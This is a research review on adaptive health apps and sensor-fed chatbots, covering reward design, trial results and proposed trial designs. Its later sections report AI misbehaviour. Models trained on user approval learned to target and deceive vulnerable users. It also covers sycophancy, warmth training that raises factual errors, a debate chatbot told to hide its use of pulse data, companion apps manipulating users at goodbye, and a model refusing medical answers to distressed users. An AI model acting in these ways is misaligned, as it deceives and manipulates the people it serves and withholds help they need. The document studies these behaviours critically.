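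For example, suppose the estimated effect is a 5% rise in steps with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the chance that the true effect is positive is 69%, so the app sends a suggestion 69% of the time. If months of data leave the estimate at 5% but shrink the standard deviation to 2 points, the chance rises to 99%. The app therefore experiments a lot when there is little evidence and less as evidence accumulates.

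Plain Thompson sampling has an obvious flaw here, which is that it considers only the next half hour. A suggestion that gets 50 steps now may also teach the person to ignore the next ten. So the algorithm keeps a running measure of recent suggestions, called the dose:

new dose = 0.95 × old dose + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision point

With five decision points a day, a suggestion still counts toward the dose at about 77% of its original weight after a day and 17% after a week. The estimated effect depends partly on this dose, so the algorithm can learn that a person responds less after a week with many notifications.

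The correction for delayed effects uses a simplified model of the future, in which today's choice changes only the dose. The algorithm calculates the future steps it expects with the higher dose and with the lower one. The difference is a hurdle that the immediate effect has to clear:

chance of sending = probability that (effect now > future loss from a higher dose)

Under the early estimate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of sending a suggestion is 69%. If the dose is high and the future loss is equivalent to 10%, that chance falls to 31%. The person then receives fewer suggestions, so her dose declines and suggestions become worthwhile again.

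The model is crude because it treats all suggestions as equally tiring. The algorithm for the 29 parents kept a separate counter for each exercise, showing how long the person had gone without it or how many times in a row they had just received it. This handles boredom with a particular exercise better, but it needs more data, and a few prompts a day don't provide much.

### Charging the learner for a prompt

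A more direct way to limit prompts is to penalize them in the reward. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act without being asked, treats silence as one of the available actions. It subtracts penalties for interruptions and questions from the benefit, so a prompt is worth sending only if it scores higher than silence.

Oralytics, a program that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, put a version of this into practice. Its algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, and a connected toothbrush records the result. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the reward in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*:

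reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. There is no penalty if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, one penalty applies when the person has been brushing well lately and has received prompts at more than about half of recent decision points. A second penalty applies when they have received prompts at more than about 80% of those points, however well they brush.

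Suppose a prompt would add 12 seconds of brushing and each penalty subtracts 20 seconds from its score. With no penalty, the prompt scores 12 and the app should probably send it, but one penalty lowers the score to −8, so the app probably shouldn't send it. The penalty stands in for harm that irritation might do later, which the toothbrush didn't measure. The researchers chose the size of the penalties by simulating how the algorithm would behave, and they judge the program by the brushing alone, without the penalties.

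### What the deployed versions achieved

Both algorithms have run in real trials, but the evidence that they learned something useful is limited. The later HeartSteps trial lasted 90 days, and Oralytics enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. In both trials, the learning algorithm made the decisions for everyone, so neither can show that learning worked better than a sensible fixed rule. Trella and colleagues planned a further randomized trial of Oralytics to begin in 2025.

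An app can also appear to personalize when it hasn't. If it sends one user far more suggestions at home than at work, it may have learned her preferences, or a few chance walks early on may have skewed its estimates. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Did We Personalize?* using HeartSteps data. They simulated users who lacked the apparent preference, reran the algorithm many times and checked how often the same pattern appeared. A company that uses a graph to show its assistant getting to know a user should have to pass the same test.

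### The same learner with two different rewards

A hypothetical assistant can offer a wind-down exercise up to five times a day. The more often it offers the exercise, the less often the user taps. In the table, the annoyance from each prompt is equivalent to losing 0.2 taps.

| Prompts per day | Chance of a tap per prompt | Taps per day | Taps minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
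| 2 | 28% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose first that the reward is a tap and the learner considers only the current prompt. Since only a prompt can earn a tap, the learner sends all five, even after the user has come to ignore nine out of ten. It ends up with fewer taps than two prompts a day would have earned, so it fails even at maximizing taps.

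Subtracting 0.2 for each prompt, with nothing else changed, makes a prompt worth sending only while the chance of a tap is above 20%, so the learner stops at a little over three a day. If it also accounts for how each prompt weakens later ones, as the HeartSteps algorithm is designed to do, it stops at two.

The result depends on the value of 0.2, which somebody had to choose. At 0.4 the assistant would send nothing, because even the first prompt of the day gets a tap only 34% of the time. A firm that earns money from use has a reason to choose a low value. The last column still measures taps, not sleep, so a learner could find the best number of prompts for an exercise that does nothing for sleep.

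### Approval as a reward

Chatbot developers can collect users' ratings of replies, but these aren't necessarily a better signal than taps. A rating measures whether the user was pleased, and a system can please people in ways that harm them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, to maximize approval from simulated users. The settings included therapy-style conversations, booking help and advice on risky choices. Some of the simulated users would approve of harmful replies, such as encouragement to return to drug use.

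The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded this behavior. In one experiment, only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, but the models still learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

We should expect this from a learner that can tell users apart. It loses no approval by behaving well towards 98% of users and badly towards the rest, so the reward gives it no incentive to treat the two groups alike. Ordinary checks would often miss the problem. If 2% of conversations went badly, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 13% of the time, and the average satisfaction score would look excellent.

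The researchers tried two obvious remedies. They mixed safety training into the process and used other language models to filter out bad replies before training. Each helped in some settings, but in others it produced subtler manipulation that was harder to catch.

The users were simulated, and the researchers built the vulnerability in, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many real people would reward such replies. But something similar, though milder, soon happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because it flattered users. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published the next month, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which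 had been keeping flattery in check. Early tests had looked fine, partly because the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

In that case the model flattered everybody, with no sign that it had singled out vulnerable users. But sleep and stress data would make singling them out easier. The models in the 2024 experiment had to identify susceptible users from text. An assistant with data from a user's watch could also identify the evenings when that user is most susceptible. If the user gives more thumbs-up to agreeable replies after short nights, an assistant that learns from approval will become more agreeable after short nights, even if nobody intended this or wrote a rule for it.

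### Safeguards used in trials

Health trials already limit what a learning algorithm can do. Oralytics keeps the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80% at every decision point. With 14 decision points a week, each person gets about 3 to 11 prompts a week on average, whatever the algorithm estimates. The limits also keep every decision partly random, so researchers can measure afterwards whether the prompts worked. But someone for whom prompts are useless or harmful still gets about three a week unless she can turn them off.

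Software can also fail in ordinary ways. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), Trella and colleagues describe how they listed possible faults in advance, ranked them by severity, set up automatic alerts for the staff and gave each fault a fallback. If the algorithm could not supply decisions, the app sent prompts with a fixed probability of 50%. If a batch of brushing data was malformed, the algorithm left it out, and if an update failed, it kept using its previous estimates.

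None of this would catch a learner that correctly optimizes the wrong reward. To detect that, the company has to track an outcome the learner is not rewarded for, such as sleep a month later or how many people switch the feature off, and analyze vulnerable users separately. The assistant also has to stay silent on some randomly chosen evenings, for comparison. Tang and colleagues argue that an acceptance rate cannot establish a system's value without this kind of evidence.

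They also propose a limit that learning cannot change. The system keeps a record of what the user has permitted, which changes only when the user explicitly grants or withdraws permission. If the woman with the angry email accepts ten offers to wait, the assistant may predict that she will accept an eleventh, but it still has to ask.

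## What have trials of chatbots with sensor data found?

Giving a chatbot a user's sensor data makes the conversation feel more personal. It's unclear whether users also feel better as a result, because the studies have been small and most changed several things at once. Most of these chatbots use the data to tailor what they say, whereas HeartSteps and similar apps used it mainly to decide when to send a message.

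### How MEM-STRESS remembers a user's body

The most informative study tested MEM-STRESS, the stress-support chatbot that Shimgekar and colleagues built. Sixty adults from a university community chatted with it every other day for about four weeks. Thirty wore an Oura ring and used a version whose memory held their ring data and earlier conversations. The other thirty wore no ring and used a version whose memory held only earlier conversations. Both versions ran on the language model GPT-4.1-mini and suggested exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches practical skills for coping with distress.

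The chatbot's memory of the ring data has three layers. Episodic memory is the full archive of measurements, which the language model never reads directly. Pattern memory holds plain sentences comparing the measurements with the user's average. Semantic memory holds the model's cautious interpretation of those comparisons and a summary of past chats. The system picks the eight sentences from pattern memory that are most relevant to the user's latest message and adds a hint to each, such as suggesting a step to calm the body when heart data suggests tension.

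Comparing people with their own average makes sense, since a resting pulse of 70 may be high for one person and normal for another. But someone who sleeps five hours every night has an average of five hours, so the chatbot would treat her sleep as stable. At the first session, the average is also based on only two or three days of data. The 5% threshold for reporting a change is 21 minutes of sleep for someone who averages seven hours, well within a wearable's error for one night. With about 160 measurements a day, a few will nearly always have changed in a way that seems to fit whatever the user is upset about.

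The instruction to trust the user's own account over the data conflicts somewhat with two others in the prompt. One makes pattern memory the "primary driver" of personalization. The other has the chatbot open with a summary of the user's physical state, so the user can correct its interpretation only after reading it. But users write about a stressful event and rate their feelings before they see the opening message, so it can't influence those answers.

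### Did stress fall more with the ring data?

Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group, from 23.9 to 20.5 on a 40-point questionnaire, and by 3.6% in the other group, from 22.4 to 21.6. The difference was not statistically significant. The main statistical model estimated that stress fell by 2.3 points more in the ring group over 12 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less. These results are consistent with either a useful benefit or none. With 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations or more, roughly five times the average benefit that von Lützow and colleagues found for mental health programs delivered in daily life.

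Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people at random. People responded to one of two flyers, one of which invited them to "experience a smart wearable ring", and the researchers also filled the groups based on quotas and how many rings were available. The ring group started slightly more stressed, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. The improvement was most visible among women and people with master's degrees, the two subgroups in which ring users had started significantly more stressed.

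The two chatbots differed in more than the ring data. In the ring version, the model wrote a new opening message for every session, while the other version filled in a fixed template that quoted the user's words. The ring version also had longer summaries of past chats. A better comparison would give everyone a ring and a model-written opening, and vary only whether the model receives the data.

Individual conversations showed no sign that the ring data helped. At the start of the study, a chat raised people's ratings of how pleasant they felt by about 0.5 points with the ring data and 0.8 without it, on a nine-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heart rate was about four beats a minute lower during chats than in the hours before and after, but only ring users had these measurements, and they may just have been sitting still.

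### Where the ring data helped and where it misfired

The chatbot used the ring data, mentioning activity in 72% of sessions and sleep in 68%. It suggested TIPP, a body-calming skill that includes cold water and paced breathing, in 14.5% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for the version without ring data.

In the final questionnaire, 44% of ring users praised the chatbot's personalization, compared with 14% of those without the ring. One ring user liked that it could connect "the pressure I mentioned with my data." But the two groups rated the recommendations about equally, and most people in both groups (63% with the ring and 57% without) found the suggestions generic or repetitive.

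Almost half of the ring users (48%) reported sensor or tracking problems. For example, the ring logged one person's runs as swimming. Another person said the chatbot had called their sleep bad after nights when they had slept well and the ring had given them a high score. The chatbot could make this mistake by comparing each night with the person's average, since a good night can still be 10% shorter than usual. When the researchers closely read 15 of the ring group's conversations, they found that the data supported every statement the chatbot made about the body. Some of the misreadings may therefore have been accurate statements that gave the wrong impression.

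Accurate data can also lead a chatbot to the wrong explanation. One participant felt guilty about a few unproductive days. The chatbot replied that their body showed signs of stress and less recovery, so a fragile mindset made sense. The participant explained that their energy had gone into travelling with their partner. The ring had correctly recorded more activity, but its data didn't show that they were on holiday.

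Another participant concluded that poor sleep caused their high daily stress. The instructions for the semantic summary told the model not to claim causality, and nobody had tested whether sleep was the cause. Cautious wording in a prompt may not stop a user from drawing a causal conclusion.

Other users wanted more from the data. One complained that the chatbot restated obvious facts, such as that the user had moved less and slept worse, and wanted it to notice that a better night had followed a walk. Another couldn't tell that it was using the ring data. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend presenting a change as a question about the user's situation and storing the answer alongside the data. In the email example, the assistant could mention the short night and ask whether it is related to the message. If the woman says no, the assistant should accept her answer.

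### Smaller studies, mostly of perceived quality

Several smaller projects combine language models with data about a person's state or schedule. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (Wang, Griffith and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of HealthGuru, a sleep chatbot that uses data from an Oura ring. MindScape turns phone data into journaling prompts, and *Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) examines whether students' behaviour changed after they journaled. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (Rao, Taj and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 adapted stress exercises to events in students' calendars.

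EmBot opens a chat when a wearable detects stress. Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026) showed it to mental health experts in *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*. UbiMyTherapist adds a record of the user's emotions to a therapy-style chatbot. Its developer, Al Ghoul (2026), evaluated it in a doctoral thesis, *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*.

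| System | Participants | Control condition | Wellbeing | Perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGuru | 16 adults, eight weeks | A simpler chatbot that also read the ring | Slept 22 minutes longer; sleep score did not clearly change | Better |
| MindScape | 20 students, eight weeks | No separate group; generic prompts in the last two weeks | Self-reported gains over the study | Not compared |
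| Calendar messages | 8 students, one week | None | Not measured | Mixed |
| EmBot | 15 experts, one interview each | None | Not measured | Interested but cautious |
| UbiMyTherapist | 24 adults, one session each | Three simpler versions | Not measured | Better |

HealthGuru had a stronger design than MEM-STRESS in one way, because every participant used both chatbots, for 20 days each and in varying order. It tested two additions, a set of behaviour-change techniques and an algorithm that learned which activities, such as walking or yoga, to recommend in which conditions. But both chatbots could read the ring data, so the study didn't test whether the data helps.

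The extra 22 minutes of sleep is encouraging but uncertain. Of the eight ring measurements Wang and colleagues compared, only sleep duration and an activity score improved significantly. They report the same test statistic and p-value for both, which may be a copying error. The sleep score, which was the reward the algorithm was supposed to increase, did not change significantly. The algorithm also had very little data to learn from. For each activity, it had to estimate 16 weights, one for each indicator of time of day, temperature or weather, from about five weeks of data per person.

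The evidence for MindScape is weaker. Every student received journaling prompts based on phone data for six weeks and then generic prompts for two. Their reported wellbeing improved over the eight weeks, but there was no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from keeping a journal or from the time of term rather than from the use of phone data.

Mehjabin and colleagues compared the relevant behaviour in the three days before and after each of 369 journal entries. It improved in 46% of cases. If writing had no effect, we'd expect improvement in close to half, so the result gives little sign that the prompts changed behaviour overall. Behaviours that depend on other people improved least often, for example 22% for conversations at places to eat, while walking improved in 58% of cases. That difference may partly come from the scoring, which counted unchanged behaviour as a failure.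 A student who rarely cycles will usually record zero minutes both before and after an entry, which could explain why cycling improved in only 12.5% of cases even though it requires nobody else.

Public descriptions of UbiMyTherapist include capabilities that its user study did not test. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes a system that detects distress before the user asks for help, and the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* describes continuous monitoring. In the study, 24 people played fictional characters, such as a student before exams or someone grieving for a friend. Al Ghoul used simulated emotional records to match these characters, and the chatbot responded only when someone typed a message.

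Participants rated four versions of a chatbot on how much the conversation resembled therapy, from 1 to 5. Plain GPT-4o scored 1.25. Adding a therapist-style prompt raised the score to 3.38, and adding access to a therapy textbook raised it to 3.92. The full version, which also had the character's personal history and emotional records, scored 4.50. Most of the gain came from the prompt, and the last increase can't be attributed to the emotional records because the personal history was added at the same time.

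The order in which participants used the versions probably favoured the full one. Plain GPT-4o always came third, and 16 of the 24 participants used the full version immediately after it. Five mental health professionals who read transcripts saw a smaller advantage, with an average of 4.02 for the full version and 3.82 for the prompt-only version, but they rated only three conversations per version.

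The calendar study used no body sensors, but it shows how messages can go wrong without enough context. Rao and colleagues picked events at random, so many messages were about events that weren't stressful. One student who was going to watch a show received an exercise meant for a performer. Another was looking forward to an event until a message asked whether they felt excited, anxious or both, and then thought "maybe, I am anxious about it." The false-feedback experiments on sleep suggested a similar effect.

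The experts who tried EmBot saw simulated stress alerts. Some liked the idea of a chatbot that contacts users first, but they wanted it to explain what it had detected and to limit its alerts. Dongre and colleagues also report a concern that users may give more authority to a chatbot that starts from data about their bodies than to an ordinary one. This concern is more plausible because one MEM-STRESS participant accepted a causal story about sleep.

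### What changes when a model writes the intervention

Researchers running HeartSteps could read every suggestion before the trial began. When a language model writes the messages, there is no fixed set to review. Two people with the same sleep record can get different advice, and so can one person who asks twice. The trial therefore tests a procedure for producing messages, which includes a particular model, its prompt, the data it receives and its memory of the user.

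MEM-STRESS limited this variation by using one dated version of the model, publishing the prompts and restricting advice to a list of 48 skills. The prompt specified exactly one skill at a time, but the ring version named an average of 1.8 per session. It named grounding, which directs attention to what a person can see, hear or feel, in 61% of sessions and never named 17 of the skills. Because the prompt only roughly indicates what users received, researchers have to record what the model wrote.

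The treatment can also change during the trial. Suppose an assistant's messages raise next-day mood by 0.2 points until its provider updates the model halfway through, and lower it by 0.1 points afterwards. The average effect over the trial is +0.05 points, which describes neither version. If everyone started on the same day, the decline would also look the same as people losing interest. Staggered start dates would help separate these explanations, because an update would affect everyone on the same date but at different stages of their participation.

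Keeping the model fixed avoids this problem but limits how long the result stays useful. If the provider later replaces the model, the company needs new evidence, perhaps from a smaller trial that randomly assigns conversations to the old and new versions. Researchers can also sort the messages into types afterwards and compare how well each type worked, but that comparison is not randomized, because the type depended on what the user wrote. If breathing exercises appear to work badly, the model may have offered them to people in the worst moods.

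### A micro-randomized trial for an assistant

A general assistant needs a trial that isolates the effect of the state estimate. The simplest way is to randomize, in each conversation, whether the model receives the estimate. The following design would do this for an assistant that drafts emails and manages a calendar.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision point | The start of each conversation |
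| Availability | The watch has data for last night, the user hasn't paused the trial, and there is no sign of a crisis |
| Options | Give the model a short summary of sleep and stress, or give it nothing |
| Probability | 50% each |
| Moderators | The summary itself, the kind of task, the time of day, and the user's own morning rating of sleep |
| Proximal outcomes | Task success, next-day mood and next-day regret |
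| Distal outcomes | Progress on a goal the user chose at enrolment, and perceived stress, both after six months |

Participants would agree to the random draws in advance and could leave at any time. The researchers would prompt the model to mention the data whenever it affects a reply, so that the trial doesn't rely on hidden adaptation. Users will then often realise that the model has the estimate, and their ratings may reflect what they think of the feature, so the researchers should also record what users do, such as whether they rewrite a draft or repeat a request within the hour.

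The system has to keep the state summary out of the assistant's ordinary memory. If the assistant notes on Monday that the user is sleeping badly and reads that note on Tuesday, withholding Tuesday's summary doesn't create a valid comparison. For the same reason, each draw should cover a new conversation that doesn't include text from earlier ones.

A task succeeds if the user says at the end of the conversation that she got what she asked for. Holding back an email counts as a failure unless she agreed to wait. To measure regret, the assistant would name the task the next day and ask whether she wishes she had not done it, and whether she wishes she had done something she put off. Without the second question, an assistant could reduce measured regret by getting less done.

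The researchers should decide beforehand how to weigh these outcomes. Suppose using the estimate lowers the share of tasks that users regret from 10% to 8%, but also lowers the share that succeed from 90% to 85%. Many users would reject that trade, but a company could make the feature look like a success by reporting only regret.

Detecting a fall in regret from 10% to 8% with 80% power takes about 6,400 conversations, if we treat them as independent. It would be more useful to know whether regret falls after short nights. If one night in five is short and people answer half of the next-day questions, that takes about 64,000 conversations, or roughly 570 people having two a day for eight weeks. The effect on mood will be harder to detect, because a user may have several conversations in a day with different draws but give only one mood rating the next morning.

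The distal outcomes require a comparison group, which MEM-STRESS had but did not assign at random. At the start, the researchers could randomly assign 600 people to the design above and 300 to the same assistant and watch, but without sending the model any estimates. They could stop the next-day questions after eight weeks, since few people would keep answering them, and continue the random draws until month six. If everyone completed the final questionnaire, a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in perceived stress. Everyone should answer it on a day without a chat, because people in MEM-STRESS answered the stress questions right after a conversation, which may have lowered their scores.

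## Can adapting to a person's state mislead or manipulate them?

A system that adapts to how people feel could use the same information to change their minds or to keep them talking. In one small experiment, a chatbot with access to heart and pupil data was more persuasive, though the data may not have been the reason. Even without sensors, training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, and emotional appeals can keep people in a chat they have said they want to leave.

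### A debate with a chatbot that reads the pulse

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot in virtual reality. Each person rated 20 statements on subjects such as education and the cost of living, picked four on which they held a clear opinion, and debated each one aloud for six to eight minutes. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, always took the opposite side and replied in at most two sentences. After each debate, people rated from 1 to 7 how persuasive it had been and how far they now agreed with the statement.

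The headset measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. In two of the four debates, the software gave the model the person's resting averages for both and how much each had varied during their latest turn. It also instructed the model to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two debates, the model got neither the data nor the instructions. Participants knew nothing about this during the first two debates, one of each kind. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more debate of each kind.

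While the sensing was hidden, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 on average when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across the whole study, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 debates with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%), excluding three debates that began from a neutral rating. Sensing added an average of 0.57 points of movement on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). The true effect could be close to nothing, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

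The experiment doesn't show that the model could tell when an argument had affected someone, because the model was given the data and the instructions to adapt together, and the researchers did not test whether the inferred states were right. In a pilot, four researchers judged whether replies adapted to emotion. They judged that nearly all did when the model had both the data and the instructions, but only 15% did with the instructions alone and 3% with the data alone. So the model seems to need some data to react to, but the data may not have to be accurate. A useful control would give the model someone else's heartbeat data. If the model were just as persuasive, its persuasiveness would not depend on the person's real state.

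The transcripts point to a simpler explanation. On average, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with sensing, compared with 92% without it. An opponent who answers nearly every point with a question may be less convincing than one who makes a case. If so, telling the model to ask fewer questions would have worked equally well without a sensor.

### Larger studies find small gains from personalizing

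Wei and colleagues cite two large studies, both led by Kobi Hackenburg, that found little benefit from tailoring political messages to the recipient once the generic prompt was strong. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, so the evidence is mixed.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested political ads that matched the reader's personality. The effects were consistent across four studies but "rather small". In a simulation based on the results, replacing typically mismatched ads with perfectly matched ones persuaded about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. The simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad above the middle of a persuasiveness scale, which is easier to achieve than changing their vote. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues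 that the difference between a good ad and a bad one is typically far larger than the difference between a personalized ad and a generic one.

That fits the simpler explanation of the virtual reality debates, that sensing changed the chatbot's style and the new style was better for nearly everyone. The large studies don't settle whether adapting to a pulse is an exception, because they tailored messages to fairly stable facts about people, while a pulse changes during the conversation. But 24 people are too few to show that it is. For now, the position a company tells its assistant to argue for probably matters much more than whether the assistant can read a pulse.

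### Warmth, sadness and factual error

An assistant can mislead someone without arguing for anything. For example, it may try to be kind by agreeing with a sad user who is wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning, then trained the models on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and retrained models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

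On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', though the paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, a false belief, or both to the questions. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

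| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| The user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. The users in this experiment stated their sadness in words, and the warm models were warm to everyone. An assistant that becomes warmer when a sensor suggests sadness would combine the two conditions that produced the largest gap in the second row. None of these studies tested such an assistant. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a prompt instead of training for it, they found similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

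In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026) argued that training of any kind on these conversations causes the loss of accuracy, whether or not the replies are warm. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell about as much with the original replies as with the warm ones: by 7.0 and 6.7 points respectively on trivia, and by 5.0 and 5.3 points on medical questions.

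Ibrahim and colleagues ran their own control, which supported the opposite conclusion. They trained three of their larger models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, direct style, and those models did about as well as the original models or better. Both results may be right. A small model can lose knowledge from almost any extra training (the smallest warm model in the first study also did worse on a general knowledge test), and the reply paper used about ten times as many conversations. A cold style might also improve accuracy by itself, which would hide some of the harm from training. Training larger models on the original, unrewritten replies would help to settle this.

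The reply does little to weaken the finding about sadness. Shi and colleagues tested emotional questions, but on warm models trained on different data that was closer to the test questions. Emotional wording lowered the warm Llama's trivia accuracy by five points and the original Llama's by four, so there was little sign that warmth made the drop worse. But that result averages over sad, angry, happy and desperate users. The evidence for extra errors with sad users therefore comes from one good study of five models, none of them recent.

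Emotional wording usually has little effect on how accurately a model without warmth training answers factual questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found changes in accuracy of less than 2%. Giving a model a personality has mixed results. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small models agreeable personas, which made some of them much more likely to flatter users but had no effect or the opposite effect on others.

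A user's distress can also make a model too cautious to be useful. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% when the questions were worded emotionally. It sometimes pointed the user to crisis services instead of answering, but an upset person who asks about a drug dose, for example, still needs to know the dose.

### A kinder tone or a different claim?

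Suppose the woman with the angry email asks the assistant to confirm that her colleague's deadline was Tuesday, but the calendar shows Thursday. An assistant that has detected that she slept badly might say that the week sounds exhausting and then give the right date. This changes the tone, probably in a way she would welcome. If it agrees that the deadline was Tuesday, or drafts the email without mentioning the date, it has misled her. The omission is easier to miss because every sentence in the draft could be true.

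One way to test whether an assistant misleads people when it adapts to their state is to send it the same request several times with different sleep and stress data, then compare the claims in the replies, ignoring differences in wording. The replies should give the same dates, prices, and risks, and express the same confidence. Some advice should change, since five hours of sleep is a good reason to advise against a long drive tonight.

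Most evaluations don't separate tone from substance as cleanly as *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested how six commercial models responded to rash plans. In one, an office worker with 500 followers, about $75 a month from essays and six months of savings wants to quit and write full-time. The researchers presented the same facts over the same number of turns, with or without expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation. Distress raised the models' average endorsement of the plans from 18.6 to 31.5 out of 100. Endorsement rose significantly in five of the six models, by between 10 and 23 points. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 10.1 to 6.9.

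These models are much newer than the ones in the warmth studies, and the researchers had not altered them, so the result deserves attention. But the score adds up eight items, each worth up to 12.5 points, including "supportive tone", praise, encouragement and optimism. A model could gain 12.9 points by being kinder while keeping every warning about money and risk. Burnout is also a reason to leave a job, so some extra support for quitting may be sensible advice. The study shows that users' distress changes how the models respond, but the total score can't show how much of the change was in the advice itself.

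Some evidence suggests that a model can adapt its tone without becoming less accurate. Shi and colleagues found that prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere cut its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for empathy with emotional content and directness with factual content gave the best trivia score of the eight they tried. Neither prompt stopped the model from agreeing with users' opinions. Even with the most effective prompt, it agreed 89% of the time.

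### Emotional appeals at goodbye

The clearest examples of manipulation come from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users explicitly said goodbye in 12% to 23% of chats, and more often in longer ones. A goodbye gives the app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

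The researchers audited six popular apps, testing 200 goodbyes on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people classified the replies. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 27% from Character.ai and 14% from Chai. They found none from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and is a public benefit corporation. The average is 37% without Flourish and 31% with it. The users were simulated and the chats were short, so the rate may differ for someone who has used an app for months.

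In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built. They then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of these replies (the neutral one had different wording) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

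| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

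All five appeals kept people chatting longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the others. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of them. Among 250 people who kept writing after an appeal, 75% repeated that they wanted to go, and many were being polite. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't need a long relationship.

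An extra minute is a small harm, and these were paid participants whom the researchers had told to say goodbye. It is more worrying that the most effective appeal did not make people want to quit the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that watches for complaints and cancellations would probably drop the clingy messages and keep this appeal.

Interviews suggest that some long-term users experience much worse. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had had romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that coaxed them into more conversation, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited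 partly among people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study can't show how common this is.

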